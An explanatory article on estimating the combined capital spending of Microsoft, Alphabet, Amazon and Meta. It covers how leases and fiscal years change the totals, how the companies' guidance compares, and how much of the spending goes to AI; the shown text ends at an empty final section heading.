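# Combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta: how the total is estimated, forecast and revised

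## What the combined figure counts and how it has grown

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as land, buildings and servers. Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Amazon and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) spend more on data centers than any other companies. Analysts add up their capex to gauge how fast the physical infrastructure for artificial intelligence is growing. The combined figure rose from about $155 billion in 2023 to about $416 billion in 2025. The companies' own forecasts for 2026, called guidance, total $720–740 billion.

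These totals cover all of the four companies' capital spending, and none of the companies publishes the share that goes to AI. Amazon (2026) wrote in its results for 2025 that the year's increase in spending on property and equipment "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence", but gave no amount. A headline about "$416 billion of AI spending" is therefore imprecise, because the figure also includes Amazon's warehouses, trucks and satellites.

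### Capital expenditure, depreciation and leases

Running costs such as wages, electricity and rent reduce a company's profit in the year they fall due. The cash for capex leaves at once, but the accounts spread the cost over the years the asset is in use, and each year's share is called depreciation. A server that costs $60,000 and lasts six years reduces profit by $10,000 a year. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally on the technology blog Platformonomics, Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Alphabet as giving its servers and networking equipment useful lives of six years and its data centers seven to 40 years.

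When capital spending rises fast, depreciation lags far behind. Meta (2026) reported capex of $72.2 billion for 2025 and depreciation and amortization of only $18.6 billion, some of it for things Meta had bought years earlier. Capex immediately reduces free cash flow, which is roughly the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Amazon made a profit of $77.7 billion in 2025 but had free cash flow of $11.2 billion. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier.

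Leases complicate the combined figure because a company can use a data center without buying it. Suppose a company buys a $1 billion data center outright and the building will last 25 years. The company's cash flow statement for that year shows $1 billion of purchases of property and equipment, which is called cash capex. Depreciation then reduces profit by $40 million in each of the next 25 years.

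The company could instead sign a 20-year lease at about $80 million a year. At 5% interest, those payments are worth $1 billion on the day the lease begins. Because the lease covers most of the building's life and all of its value, accountants class it as a finance lease and treat it much like a purchase with borrowed money. The building goes onto the company's books at $1 billion. Of the first year's $80 million, about $50 million is interest and $30 million pays down the debt. First-year capex is therefore zero if it includes only cash purchases, $1 billion if it includes the full value of new finance leases when they start, as Microsoft's figure does, or $30 million if it includes the repayments, as Meta's does.

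Or the company could lease the same building for ten years at $80 million a year and then hand it back, which is an operating lease. It records the $80 million each year as rent, a running cost, and capex is zero on every one of those counts, although the building could hold the same servers. The post on the second quarter in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) quotes Microsoft's rule: "Finance leases are included in capital expenditures while operating leases are not." Amazon took on $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases in 2025, none of which is in its capex.

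Cash capex also counts purchases when companies pay for them rather than when they receive them. The value of property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.2 billion during 2025. Amazon may already have been using these assets, but the payments will count toward capex in a later period.

### The totals since 2023

The argument for counting only these four companies is that no other company spends on the same scale. Charles Fitzgerald's yearly review for Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, compares them with Oracle, the software and cloud company most often added as a fifth. Amazon and Microsoft each increased their annual capex in 2025 by roughly as much as Oracle has spent on capex in its entire history. Even Meta, the smallest spender of the four, spent tens of billions of dollars more than the oil company Saudi Aramco or the chipmaker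 TSMC. Some lists include more companies. The bank Morgan Stanley counts 11 "hyperscalers", or operators of very large data centers, and Synergy Research counts 21.

Fitzgerald's tally covers company-wide purchases of property and equipment, plus assets that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta acquire through finance leases, which Alphabet does not use. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

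| Period | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | – | 155 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 118 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 416 |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 19.8 | 133 |
| April–June 2026 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 31.1 | 172 |
| July–September 2026 | 78.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 210 |
| Guidance for all of 2026 | 220 | 170 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

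The total rose 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and current guidance implies a rise of 73% to 78% in 2026. Year-over-year growth has accelerated during 2026, from 72% in the first quarter (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, post on the first quarter, 2026) to 77% in the second and 84% in the third. The four companies spent more between April and June 2026 than in all of 2023.

The table matches the companies' published figures where they report the components. In 2025, Amazon paid $131.8 billion in cash for property and equipment and acquired another $2.9 billion under finance leases, for a total of $134.7 billion. Meta spent $69.7 billion on purchases and $2.5 billion on finance-lease repayments, for a total of $72.2 billion. Microsoft's $118 billion is harder to check against a single published figure because its financial year ends in June, so a calendar year covers parts of two financial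 years. A partial check is possible for one quarter. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* gives the company's capex for October to December 2025 as $37.5 billion, including $6.7 billion of finance leases. Platformonomics reports a 15% fall in the following quarter, which implies about $31.9 billion, the figure in the table. The Microsoft figure for July to September 2026 comes from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, which also gives $51.4 billion for Alphabet.

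The guidance dates from late October 2026. Microsoft's $170 billion would be higher without an accounting change that turned about $15 billion of planned finance leases into operating leases. The companies should publish full-year figures for 2026 around late January and early February 2027, based on when they published their last year-end results.

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, and their guidance implies another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. To reach their guidance, Microsoft would have to spend about $52 billion in the quarter, Alphabet $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion, which would be a record for each. Amazon would have to spend only about $41 billion, barely half of what it spent in the third quarter. Such a sharp drop is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement, which Fitzgerald quotes, that it will "spend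 meaningfully more in 2027".

A likelier explanation is that Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, while the $179 billion in the tally so far includes finance leases. That would mean far more finance leasing than in 2025, when Amazon's new finance leases were only $2.9 billion, so the explanation can't be confirmed until the year-end accounts appear. If it is right, the 2026 total on Fitzgerald's definition could well exceed $740 billion without any company exceeding its own forecast.

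Part of the growth in spending pays for more expensive components rather than more computing capacity. In April 2026, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned spending for the year to higher component prices. Three months later, Amazon raised its forecast by about $20 billion, citing the cost of memory chips. Together, these amounts total about $45 billion, or about 6% of the combined guidance, without counting any effect of higher prices at Alphabet or Meta.

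### Four companies, five or nine

Totals for the four companies' capital spending in 2025 differ by tens of billions of dollars depending on what they count. Fitzgerald's total of $416 billion includes finance leases and all of Amazon's capital spending, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring what the companies spend overall. Counting only cash purchases lowers the total to about $382 billion. Most of the difference is Microsoft, which by Platformonomics' count acquired about $29 billion of infrastructure through finance leases that year. Someone interested in data centers has a good reason to include the leases but count only Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, which accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion. This brings the total to about $378 billion.

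Including Oracle raises the total. The research organization Epoch AI, in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, found that the four companies and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. It projects $770 billion for 2026 if growth continues at 70% a year, which suggests a 2025 figure of about $450 billion, some $35 billion above Fitzgerald's. Oracle probably accounts for most of that gap but perhaps not all of it, since Epoch AI counted cash spending and new finance leases from regulatory filings for every company, while Fitzgerald's number for Meta counts only repayments on leases, not new ones.

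Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* tracks the same five companies but uses a narrower measure, the cash purchases reported in their filings. The dashboard leaves out the latest quarter until all five have filed, because a total with one company missing would look like a fall in spending.

Five-company totals don't always cover these five companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, arrived at $828 billion for 2026 by adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to the four. SpaceX accounts for up to $88 billion of that sum, and the remaining $740 billion is the top of the four companies' combined guidance.

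The widest of the common totals comes from TrendForce, an electronics supply chain research firm. It covers nine companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu from China. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* puts the firm's latest forecast for 2026 at $957 billion, a rise of 106%. TrendForce's August 2026 forecast was $886.7 billion. The five American companies made up nearly 90% of that total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), which leaves roughly $90 billion for the four Chinese companies.

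TrendForce's growth rate needs more care than its total, because it appears to rest on a 2025 figure that is too low. A rise of 106% to $957 billion implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, only some $15 billion more than Epoch AI's apparent figure for five of them. The other four, all Chinese, probably spent more than that. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) describes Microsoft's guidance at the time, $190 billion, as growth of approximately 130%, which implies that Microsoft's 2025 capex was about $83 billion. Fitzgerald's tally puts it at $118 billion, but removing finance leases brings that close to $83 billion. Microsoft's $190 billion did include finance leases, so TrendForce appears to have compared a year with leases to a year without them. On Fitzgerald's figure, the growth would have been 61%. Adding the missing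 $35 billion would raise the nine-company total for 2025 to about $500 billion and reduce the 106% rise to about 91%.

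## How different company accounts are made comparable

The four companies all publish a capital expenditure figure, but they don't count the same things in it, so adding up the headline figures mixes cash payments with the value of new leases. An analyst can use this mixed total, which is quick, or rebuild each company's figure from its filings.

### What each company calls capex

Microsoft's definition of capex is the broadest. For July to September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported capex of $34.9 billion, although it paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. New finance leases, mostly for large data center sites, accounted for $11.1 billion of the $15.5 billion difference. Microsoft attributed the rest to the timing of payments for goods it had already received, which implies about $4.4 billion of equipment it had not yet paid for.

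Timing can also have the opposite effect, making cash payments and new finance leases add up to more than reported capex. From April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) paid $35.8 billion in cash and added $5.6 billion of finance leases, slightly more than the $41 billion of capex it reported, presumably because it was paying for earlier deliveries a little faster than new ones arrived. Estimates can miss the timing effect by treating the whole gap between capex and cash payments as leasing. Platformonomics put finance leases at 44% of Microsoft's spending in the 2025 quarter, which matches the full $15.5 billion gap, but the leases Microsoft reported come to 32%.

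Meta counts its cash purchases plus the principal it repays on finance leases, and its guidance uses the same definition.

Alphabet reports only the cash it pays for property and equipment. In October 2025 it warned investors that the timing of payments can make this figure vary. According to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend*, Alphabet had incurred $24.1 billion of capital spending that it had not yet paid for at the end of March 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, compared with reported capex of $35.7 billion for the whole quarter.

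Amazon's guidance is also for cash capex. Platformonomics quotes its October 2026 forecast of "cash CapEx of approximately $220 billion" for the year, and Amazon had used the same term a year earlier. CFO Dive puts Amazon's capex for July to September 2025 at $34.2 billion, while Platformonomics, which adds finance leases, puts it at $36.1 billion.

The combined guidance of $720–740 billion adds together figures that the companies define differently. Amazon and Alphabet count cash spending, Meta counts cash spending and lease repayments, and Microsoft counts cash spending, new leases and equipment it has not yet paid for.

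### Epoch AI's common measure

Epoch AI applies one definition of capex to the four companies and Oracle instead of using their headline figures. It adds the cash a company paid for property, plant and equipment to the value of the assets the company obtained under new finance leases. Epoch AI extracts both numbers from the quarterly and annual accounts that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where each number has a machine-readable tag.

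The cash item is available for every company and every quarter, although Amazon files it under a different tag. The lease item has gaps. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet tag it directly, but Alphabet did so only from 2024. It described its finance lease costs for 2022 and 2023 as immaterial. Epoch AI infers Meta's new leases from the change in the gross value of its finance-lease assets, and reconstructs Oracle's from the balance of those assets and their amortization.

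Such approximations can miss leases. If Meta's gross balance rises from $5 billion to $7 billion in a quarter, the method gives $2 billion of new leases. But if $500 million of old leases ended in that quarter, Meta took on $2.5 billion of new ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may understate new leases at companies that don't report them directly.

Quarterly figures sometimes have to be calculated, because a filing may give only the total for the year so far. Alphabet, for example, spent $131.95 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $80.6 billion in the first six, so it spent about $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI calculates the fourth quarter by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total.

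Epoch AI then converts each company's financial quarters to calendar quarters. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, but its quarters match calendar quarters and only need relabeling. Oracle's year ends in May, so each of its quarters is assigned to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, September to November 2025 counts as the fourth quarter of 2025. When spending is rising fast, this slightly understates Oracle's spending, because each of its quarters starts and ends a month before the calendar quarter it is assigned to.

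Epoch AI leaves out operating leases because analysts include them less often and the data on them are less detailed. It notes that this understates the companies' investment in capacity. Its measure also excludes equipment that a company has received but not paid for. For Microsoft in July to September 2025, cash spending plus new finance leases comes to $30.5 billion, $4.4 billion less than Microsoft's own figure.

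Epoch AI excludes finance leases when it compares capex with the cash that the companies' operations bring in, because signing a lease commits a company to future payments but takes little money at the time. Capex including leases is more useful for questions about capacity, while the cash measure helps show whether the companies can pay for it.

### Three totals for the same quarter

These choices affect the total. For July to September 2025, Platformonomics counted about $114 billion for the four companies and CFO Dive counted $112.5 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave $106 billion for "the hyperscalers", without naming the companies or saying whether the figure included leases.

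MarketMinute (2026), a market news service, lists the companies behind a related Goldman figure, $527 billion for 2026, as the four plus Oracle. It is a weak source on this point because it presents the $527 billion as a Goldman target, whereas Goldman described it as the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Adding up the companies' spending gives better evidence. Zacks puts Oracle's capex for June to August 2025, the nearest Oracle quarter, at $8.5 billion. The last column of the table adds that to the four companies' figures, using Microsoft's cash payment instead of its reported capex. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

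| Company | CFO Dive | Platformonomics | Cash figures plus Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Amazon | 34.2 | 36.07 | 34.2 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 23.95 | 23.95 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 19.37 | 19.37 |
| Oracle | – | – | 8.5 |
| Total | 112.5 | 114.3 | 105.4 |

The result is within $1 billion of Goldman's figure, so Goldman very probably counted cash spending by five companies. No other obvious combination comes close. The four companies alone spent about $97 billion on the cash measure, and adding Oracle to CFO Dive's total gives $121 billion. The remaining difference could come from rounding or from small items such as the lease repayments included in Meta's $19.37 billion.

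The $8 billion difference between the Goldman and Platformonomics totals is the net result of two adjustments that partly cancel. Moving from the Platformonomics total to a cash total removes about $17 billion, nearly all of it from Microsoft, and including Oracle adds $8.5 billion. In this quarter, at least, the choice of definition changed the level of spending considerably but barely affected its year-on-year growth, which Goldman puts at 75%, Platformonomics at 76% and CFO Dive at 77%.

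### Subtracting spending to date from guidance

People often estimate a company's fourth-quarter capital spending by subtracting what it has spent so far from its guidance for the year. This works for Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet because each uses the same definition of capital spending in its results and its guidance. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, so if the spending to date includes finance leases, the estimate will be too low by the value of those leases.

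The $41 billion that Amazon seems to have left for the last quarter of 2026 comes from such a subtraction. If, for illustration, $25 billion of the $179 billion in the Platformonomics count were finance leases, Amazon would have paid $154 billion in cash and would have $66 billion left to spend instead of $41 billion.

The size of Amazon's finance leases is unclear. For January to March 2026, om.co puts Amazon's capex at about $44 billion, and Platformonomics puts it at $45.8 billion including leases, so the difference was small that quarter. If finance leases explain why Amazon's implied fourth quarter looks so low, Amazon must have taken on most of them after March.

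### Microsoft's 25-year buildings

On July 29, 2026, an accounting change reduced Microsoft's planned capital spending for the year by $15 billion without changing what the company intended to build. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, announced that Microsoft would now assume its data centers and office buildings last 25 years instead of 15, which she said reflected its operating history and expected use of the buildings. A longer life spreads depreciation over more years, but Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the financial year that had just begun, and the change had a larger effect on leases.

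Under US accounting rules, a lease counts as a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly read as 75% or more. The rating agency Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, gives 10 to 15 years as the traditional term for a US data center lease. If a new building is expected to last 15 years, a 12-year lease covers 80% of its life and is a finance lease, so Microsoft includes its value in capex. If the same building is expected to last 25 years, the lease covers only 48% and can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out, even though the rent and the servers inside are the same. Some leases will remain finance leases because they meet another test, such as payments that cover nearly all of the building's value.

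Microsoft had expected to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026. Hood lowered the figure to about $175 billion because of the change in useful lives, and said the expectation was otherwise unchanged. The headline of The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) suggests a cutback, but the article explains the lease change and reports that spending plans had not changed. CFO Dive reported that Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, did not consider the accounting change controversial.

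The change also makes quarters harder to compare. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion of capex for July to September 2026, after $41 billion in the quarter before. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone*, called the $50 billion an understatement because the old rules would have shown a steeper rise. The new building life took effect at the start of July, so the whole $15 billion falls in the second half of 2026. If Microsoft keeps leasing at a similar pace, the effect over a full year could be about twice as large. Microsoft's capex growth in the first half of 2027 will then look slower than it is, because it will be compared with a half-year under the old rule.

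Epoch AI's measure will show the same artificial drop because it includes finance leases but not operating leases. A total that counts only cash purchases won't show the drop, since it excludes both kinds of lease.

In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its forecast by another $5 billion, to $170 billion. Unlike the previous cut, this one reflected a real delay, which Microsoft blamed on late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Accounting still explained three quarters of the total $20 billion fall from $190 billion, so the total overstates how much Microsoft reduced its planned spending.

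### FactSet's two totals for 2026

Totals can differ in both what they count as capital spending and which months they cover. In July 2026, the financial data company FactSet (2026) published two figures for the four companies and Oracle. Analysts expected cash capex of more than $690 billion in the companies' 2026 financial years. The companies' guidance for calendar 2026 pointed to close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments.

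Microsoft accounts for much of the roughly $100 billion difference between them. Its 2026 financial year ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and its capex for that year was about $145 billion by its own definition. Its guidance for calendar 2026 was still $190 billion when FactSet published, so moving the year by six months accounts for about $45 billion of the difference. Finance leases account for at least another $23 billion, the amount Microsoft reported for three of the four quarters.

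Oracle's financial year creates another mismatch. Its 2026 financial year ended in May 2026, and FactSet compares its own estimates for "2026" with Oracle's guidance for the year ending in May 2027. Even the calendar-year total therefore includes some spending planned for 2027. Both of FactSet's figures are valid, but comparing them as if they measured the same year would show a jump in spending that didn't happen.

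### Leases that have not begun

Even the broadest capex totals exclude leases that a company has signed but that have not yet started, many of them for data centers still under construction. Moody's found that the four companies and Oracle had $662 billion of such leases in their most recent filings at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Leases already running, both operating and finance, came to another $307 billion. By July 2026, FactSet put the five companies' lease-related commitments outside their balance sheets at about $820 billion. Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to 9fin, a debt-market news and data service.

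Meta kept most of the cost of a very large project, its data center campus in Louisiana, out of capex. It set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build the campus and kept a 20% stake. Meta's chief financial officer said in October 2025, in remarks quoted by Platformonomics, that Meta's capex had included part of the construction cost before the venture was formed. After that, construction would stay out of capex, and Meta would record its 20% share of the remaining cost under "other investing cash flows", a separate line in the cash flow statement. Meta has since made a similar arrangement in Texas, and Platformonomics puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion.

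Meta will rent the Louisiana campus from 2029. Its filings, which Moody's quotes, describe an initial four-year commitment of about $12.3 billion, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. At the same rent, 20 years would cost about $61 billion. Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations. The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the guarantee stood at $20 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it could owe the $6 billion difference.

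Little of this appears in Meta's accounts as debt. A company includes a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. It records a payout under the guarantee only if one is probable, and Meta judged that it was not. Moody's objects that Meta could plausibly either stay and pay more rent, or leave and then may have to pay under the guarantee. Moody's may therefore add an amount to Meta's debt when it assesses the company.

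Adding these commitments to a single year's capex would overstate that year's spending, because they are the sum of rents that the companies will pay over many years. For Microsoft, adding the year's $236 billion increase in lease commitments to its $145 billion of capex would give $381 billion for the 2026 financial year. If the five companies' $662 billion of commitments ran for an average of 15 years, they would come to about $44 billion a year.

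The sum is also undiscounted, so it counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due now. A 20-year lease at $80 million a year adds $1.6 billion to such a total, even though the building is worth $1 billion. Some of the commitments will later enter capex. When one of Microsoft's finance leases begins, its value goes into that year's capex, so an analyst who had already counted it at signing would count it twice. Equipment orders have the same problem. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and any part of that spent on servers will become capex as Alphabet pays for them.

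Leases are comparable with purchases only at their discounted value, in the year they begin. Epoch AI already treats finance leases this way.

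## How much of the spending is for AI

Even a total that treats leases consistently doesn't show how much of the money goes to AI, because the companies' accounts combine AI with their other businesses, and a single building or storage system can serve both. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) think conventional services probably still bring in most of the big cloud providers' cloud revenue. Spending described as AI can also support these other services. Their paper describes nearly all of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend in its 2025 financial year as AI and data center infrastructure, but in the statement it cites, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the data centers would run both AI and cloud applications.

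### Subtracting warehouses and trucks

The simplest approach is to subtract spending that plainly has another purpose. Amazon reports capex separately for AWS, its cloud division, so the rest of its capex, $38.2 billion in 2025, can be excluded. Platformonomics calls attributing all of Amazon's capex to AWS the most common error with the company's figures. This error overstates data center spending but understates its growth rate, since AWS capex rose 81% in 2025 while the rest of Amazon's rose only about 26%.

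Removing the $38.2 billion leaves about 91% of the four companies' combined capex. That is roughly an upper limit on the AI share, because AWS also hosts websites, databases and other ordinary computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in February 2026 that demand was strong both in AI and in "the core AWS space", according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). The other three companies publish no comparable split. Alphabet's servers support Search, YouTube and its cloud customers as well as its AI models.

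### Counting only data centers

The market research firm Dell'Oro Group tracks data center spending separately from other capex. Its *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026) reports that the four companies' data center spending grew 76%. Buckley, in *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*, puts that spending at more than $340 billion, including $125 billion for Amazon.

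The $125 billion figure for Amazon is probably wrong, at least as a measure of data center spending. It is $28.5 billion more than AWS's entire capex of $96.5 billion and would leave less than $10 billion for everything else Amazon built. It would also mean that data centers took 93% of capex at Amazon but only about 76% at the other three, even though Amazon also spends on a delivery network and they don't. The figure is much closer to Amazon's total capital spending in 2025, which *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts at $128 billion. Neither the $125 billion nor the $340 billion is in Dell'Oro's press release, so the mistake may be in the article that gave those figures rather than in Dell'Oro's data.

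If the $340 billion includes the inflated Amazon number, the corrected total is about $312 billion, or 75% of combined capex. If only the Amazon number is mislabeled, $340 billion, or 82%, could still be right, since the other three companies would then have put about 86% of their capex into data centers.

Neither percentage measures the share of spending that goes to AI. Dell'Oro Group attributes part of the growth to general-purpose servers and storage for both AI and cloud work, and its analyst Baron Fung told Network World that the companies were also investing in non-AI business. AI servers need denser power and more advanced cooling than ordinary ones, so an analyst with access to a site's plans could attribute some of the costs to AI. But there is no obvious way to divide the cost of the land, the grid connection, or a storage system that holds both training data and a bank's backups.

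### Spending above the old trend

Epoch AI uses national statistics to estimate investment in AI data centers across the whole US economy. It takes business investment in computers and related equipment as a share of GDP, extends the 2015 to 2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above that trend to AI. It then adds all spending on data center construction, without subtracting a trend, and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. To make the networking estimate, it uses the revenue of the switch maker Arista to infer a world market for data center Ethernet switches of about $36 billion a year, and assigns 70% of that to the United States.

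The growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely follows US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which supports using the method for the whole economy. The method is harder to apply to the four companies because the result depends heavily on what they would have spent without AI. The table starts from their combined 2023 capex of $155 billion and uses the midpoint of current guidance, $730 billion, for 2026.

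| Assumed path of non-AI spending from 2023 | AI share in 2025 | AI share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 63% | 79% |
| 10% growth a year | 55% | 72% |
| 20% growth a year | 46% | 63% |

The baseline is also open to dispute. Microsoft was already spending heavily on AI in 2023, which makes the baseline too high and the estimated AI share too low. AWS and Meta cut their capex that year, which has the opposite effect. Epoch AI also acknowledges that companies may be holding back ordinary computer purchases while they invest in AI, in which case AI spending is larger than the excess over the trend.

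### Where "about 75%" comes from

Many articles say that about 75% of hyperscaler capex goes to AI. The figure most likely comes from a forecast by the credit research firm CreditSights. In November 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) projected that the four companies and Oracle would spend about $602 billion in 2026, with roughly 75%, or $450 billion, going to AI infrastructure and the rest to traditional cloud computing and other business lines. CreditSights offers the full report to clients, and its public summary doesn't show how it estimated the 75%.

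Other reports soon repeated the estimate without its qualifications. A month later, *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, described the same 75% and $450 billion as "directly tied" to AI, and credited CreditSights for the underlying 2026 forecast. MUFG defined AI infrastructure as servers, AI chips, data centers and equipment, which would also cover most of what a traditional cloud business buys. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) repeated MUFG's wording within days.

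By November 2026, the same percentage was being applied to a larger total. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* that about 75% of more than $700 billion was "dedicated exclusively to AI infrastructure". They work at Microsoft, but their source was a Forbes article, not company data.

A share estimated for one total may not hold for another. In February 2026, *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised the forecast for the five companies to about $750 billion. If all of the increase was for AI, AI's share would be 80%. Keeping the share at 75% assumes that planned non-AI spending also rose by about a quarter in three months, which is possible but needs justification.

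### Estimates from sites and chips

Permits, satellite images and chip sales provide evidence beyond the companies' own capex reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers individually. According to its *Datacenter Industry Model*, property records and permits reveal a project before construction starts, and repeated satellite images show grading, foundations and steel. The size of the cooling plant and generator yard indicates how much power the site can handle, and utility filings show when the power arrives.

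SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* estimates how many AI chips suppliers could make, based on their orders for wafers, packaging and memory. It tracks actual shipments separately and reconciles the two. It covers 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers.

Only SemiAnalysis's institutional customers can see its figures for power capacity by site and operator, or for chip shipments by buyer. Its data center model's capex forecasts are also restricted, and they leave out computing equipment, the largest cost of an AI data center. A subscription to its separate newsletter, which discusses hyperscaler capex, doesn't include the models.

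SemiAnalysis has published a few capex estimates. In April 2026, it projected that hyperscalers would spend about $250 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). The four companies' guidance early that year, as listed by Platformonomics, implied an increase of about $230 billion. The estimate was close to what the companies had already announced, so it doesn't show whether satellite images and permits make SemiAnalysis's estimates more accurate.

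In its public explanation of its chip estimates, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's disclosures that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates. The table applies the resulting 2025 shares to revenue of about $200 billion. This rounded figure is inferred from Epoch AI's remark that $10 billion would be about 5% of the total.

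| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Implied purchases, $ billion | Share of the company's capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 42 | 36% |
| Meta | 13% | 26 | 36% |
| Alphabet | 9% | 18 | 20% |
| Amazon | 9% | 18 | 13% |
| Four together | 52% | 104 | 25% |

The quarter of capex spent on Nvidia hardware is a minimum for AI spending, since AI servers also need buildings, power and cooling. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the server rack makes up about two-thirds of the full cost of deploying Nvidia's systems. At that ratio, $104 billion of Nvidia hardware would cost about $156 billion to deploy, or 38% of combined capex. Alphabet also spent $12–13 billion on its own AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks the total cost of deploying them was several times higher. If it was three times the spending on chips, the AI share reaches about 47%, not counting Amazon's own chips,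 AMD's chips or buildings that will house future purchases.

These estimates don't provide a fully independent check on capex, because Epoch AI used capex to adjust them. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 11%. At that level, Nvidia would have received a smaller share of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised the figure to about 13%. The estimate therefore can't independently show that AI's share of Meta's spending rose, because it partly rests on Epoch AI's assumption that it did. The Microsoft figure has better support because Epoch AI kept the analysts' estimate of 21%, and its own rough calculation from Microsoft's capex gave about 18%.

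### A worked example in gigawatts

Another way to estimate AI spending is to multiply the power capacity a company adds by the cost per gigawatt. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), Microsoft said it had added at least one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, and a gigawatt of AI data center costs $25–30 billion to build.

The cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity can be checked using the price of a single rack. Carpinelli and colleagues put the full cost of a rack with 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Epoch AI estimates that each B200 chip needs 2,080 watts once the rest of the computing equipment is included, so a rack needs about 150 kilowatts. One gigawatt would therefore power about 6,700 racks, which would cost about $30 billion. If the gigawatt also has to power cooling that adds 20% to the racks' consumption,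 it can power fewer racks and the cost falls to $25 billion.

Microsoft reported $37.5 billion of capex for the quarter, including finance leases. One gigawatt at $25–30 billion accounts for 67% to 80% of that. This range includes the 75% estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the remaining $7.5–12.5 billion isn't a measure of non-AI spending.

Timing accounts for some of the gap, because Microsoft paid for part of the new capacity in earlier quarters and spent part of the $37.5 billion on sites that would open later. When spending is rising, the amount spent on later sites is usually the larger of the two. Replacing old servers also costs money without necessarily adding power capacity.

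Other errors make the $25–30 billion estimate too high. Some of the gigawatt may serve ordinary cloud computing, which needs cheaper servers. Some may also be in buildings that Microsoft rents under operating leases, where only the equipment counts as capex. If the gigawatt cost $30 billion, two-thirds of it for equipment, and 400 megawatts were in such buildings, its capex would be $26 billion. The gap would then widen from $7.5 billion to $11.5 billion without any change in Microsoft's AI spending.

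### Higher prices or more computers

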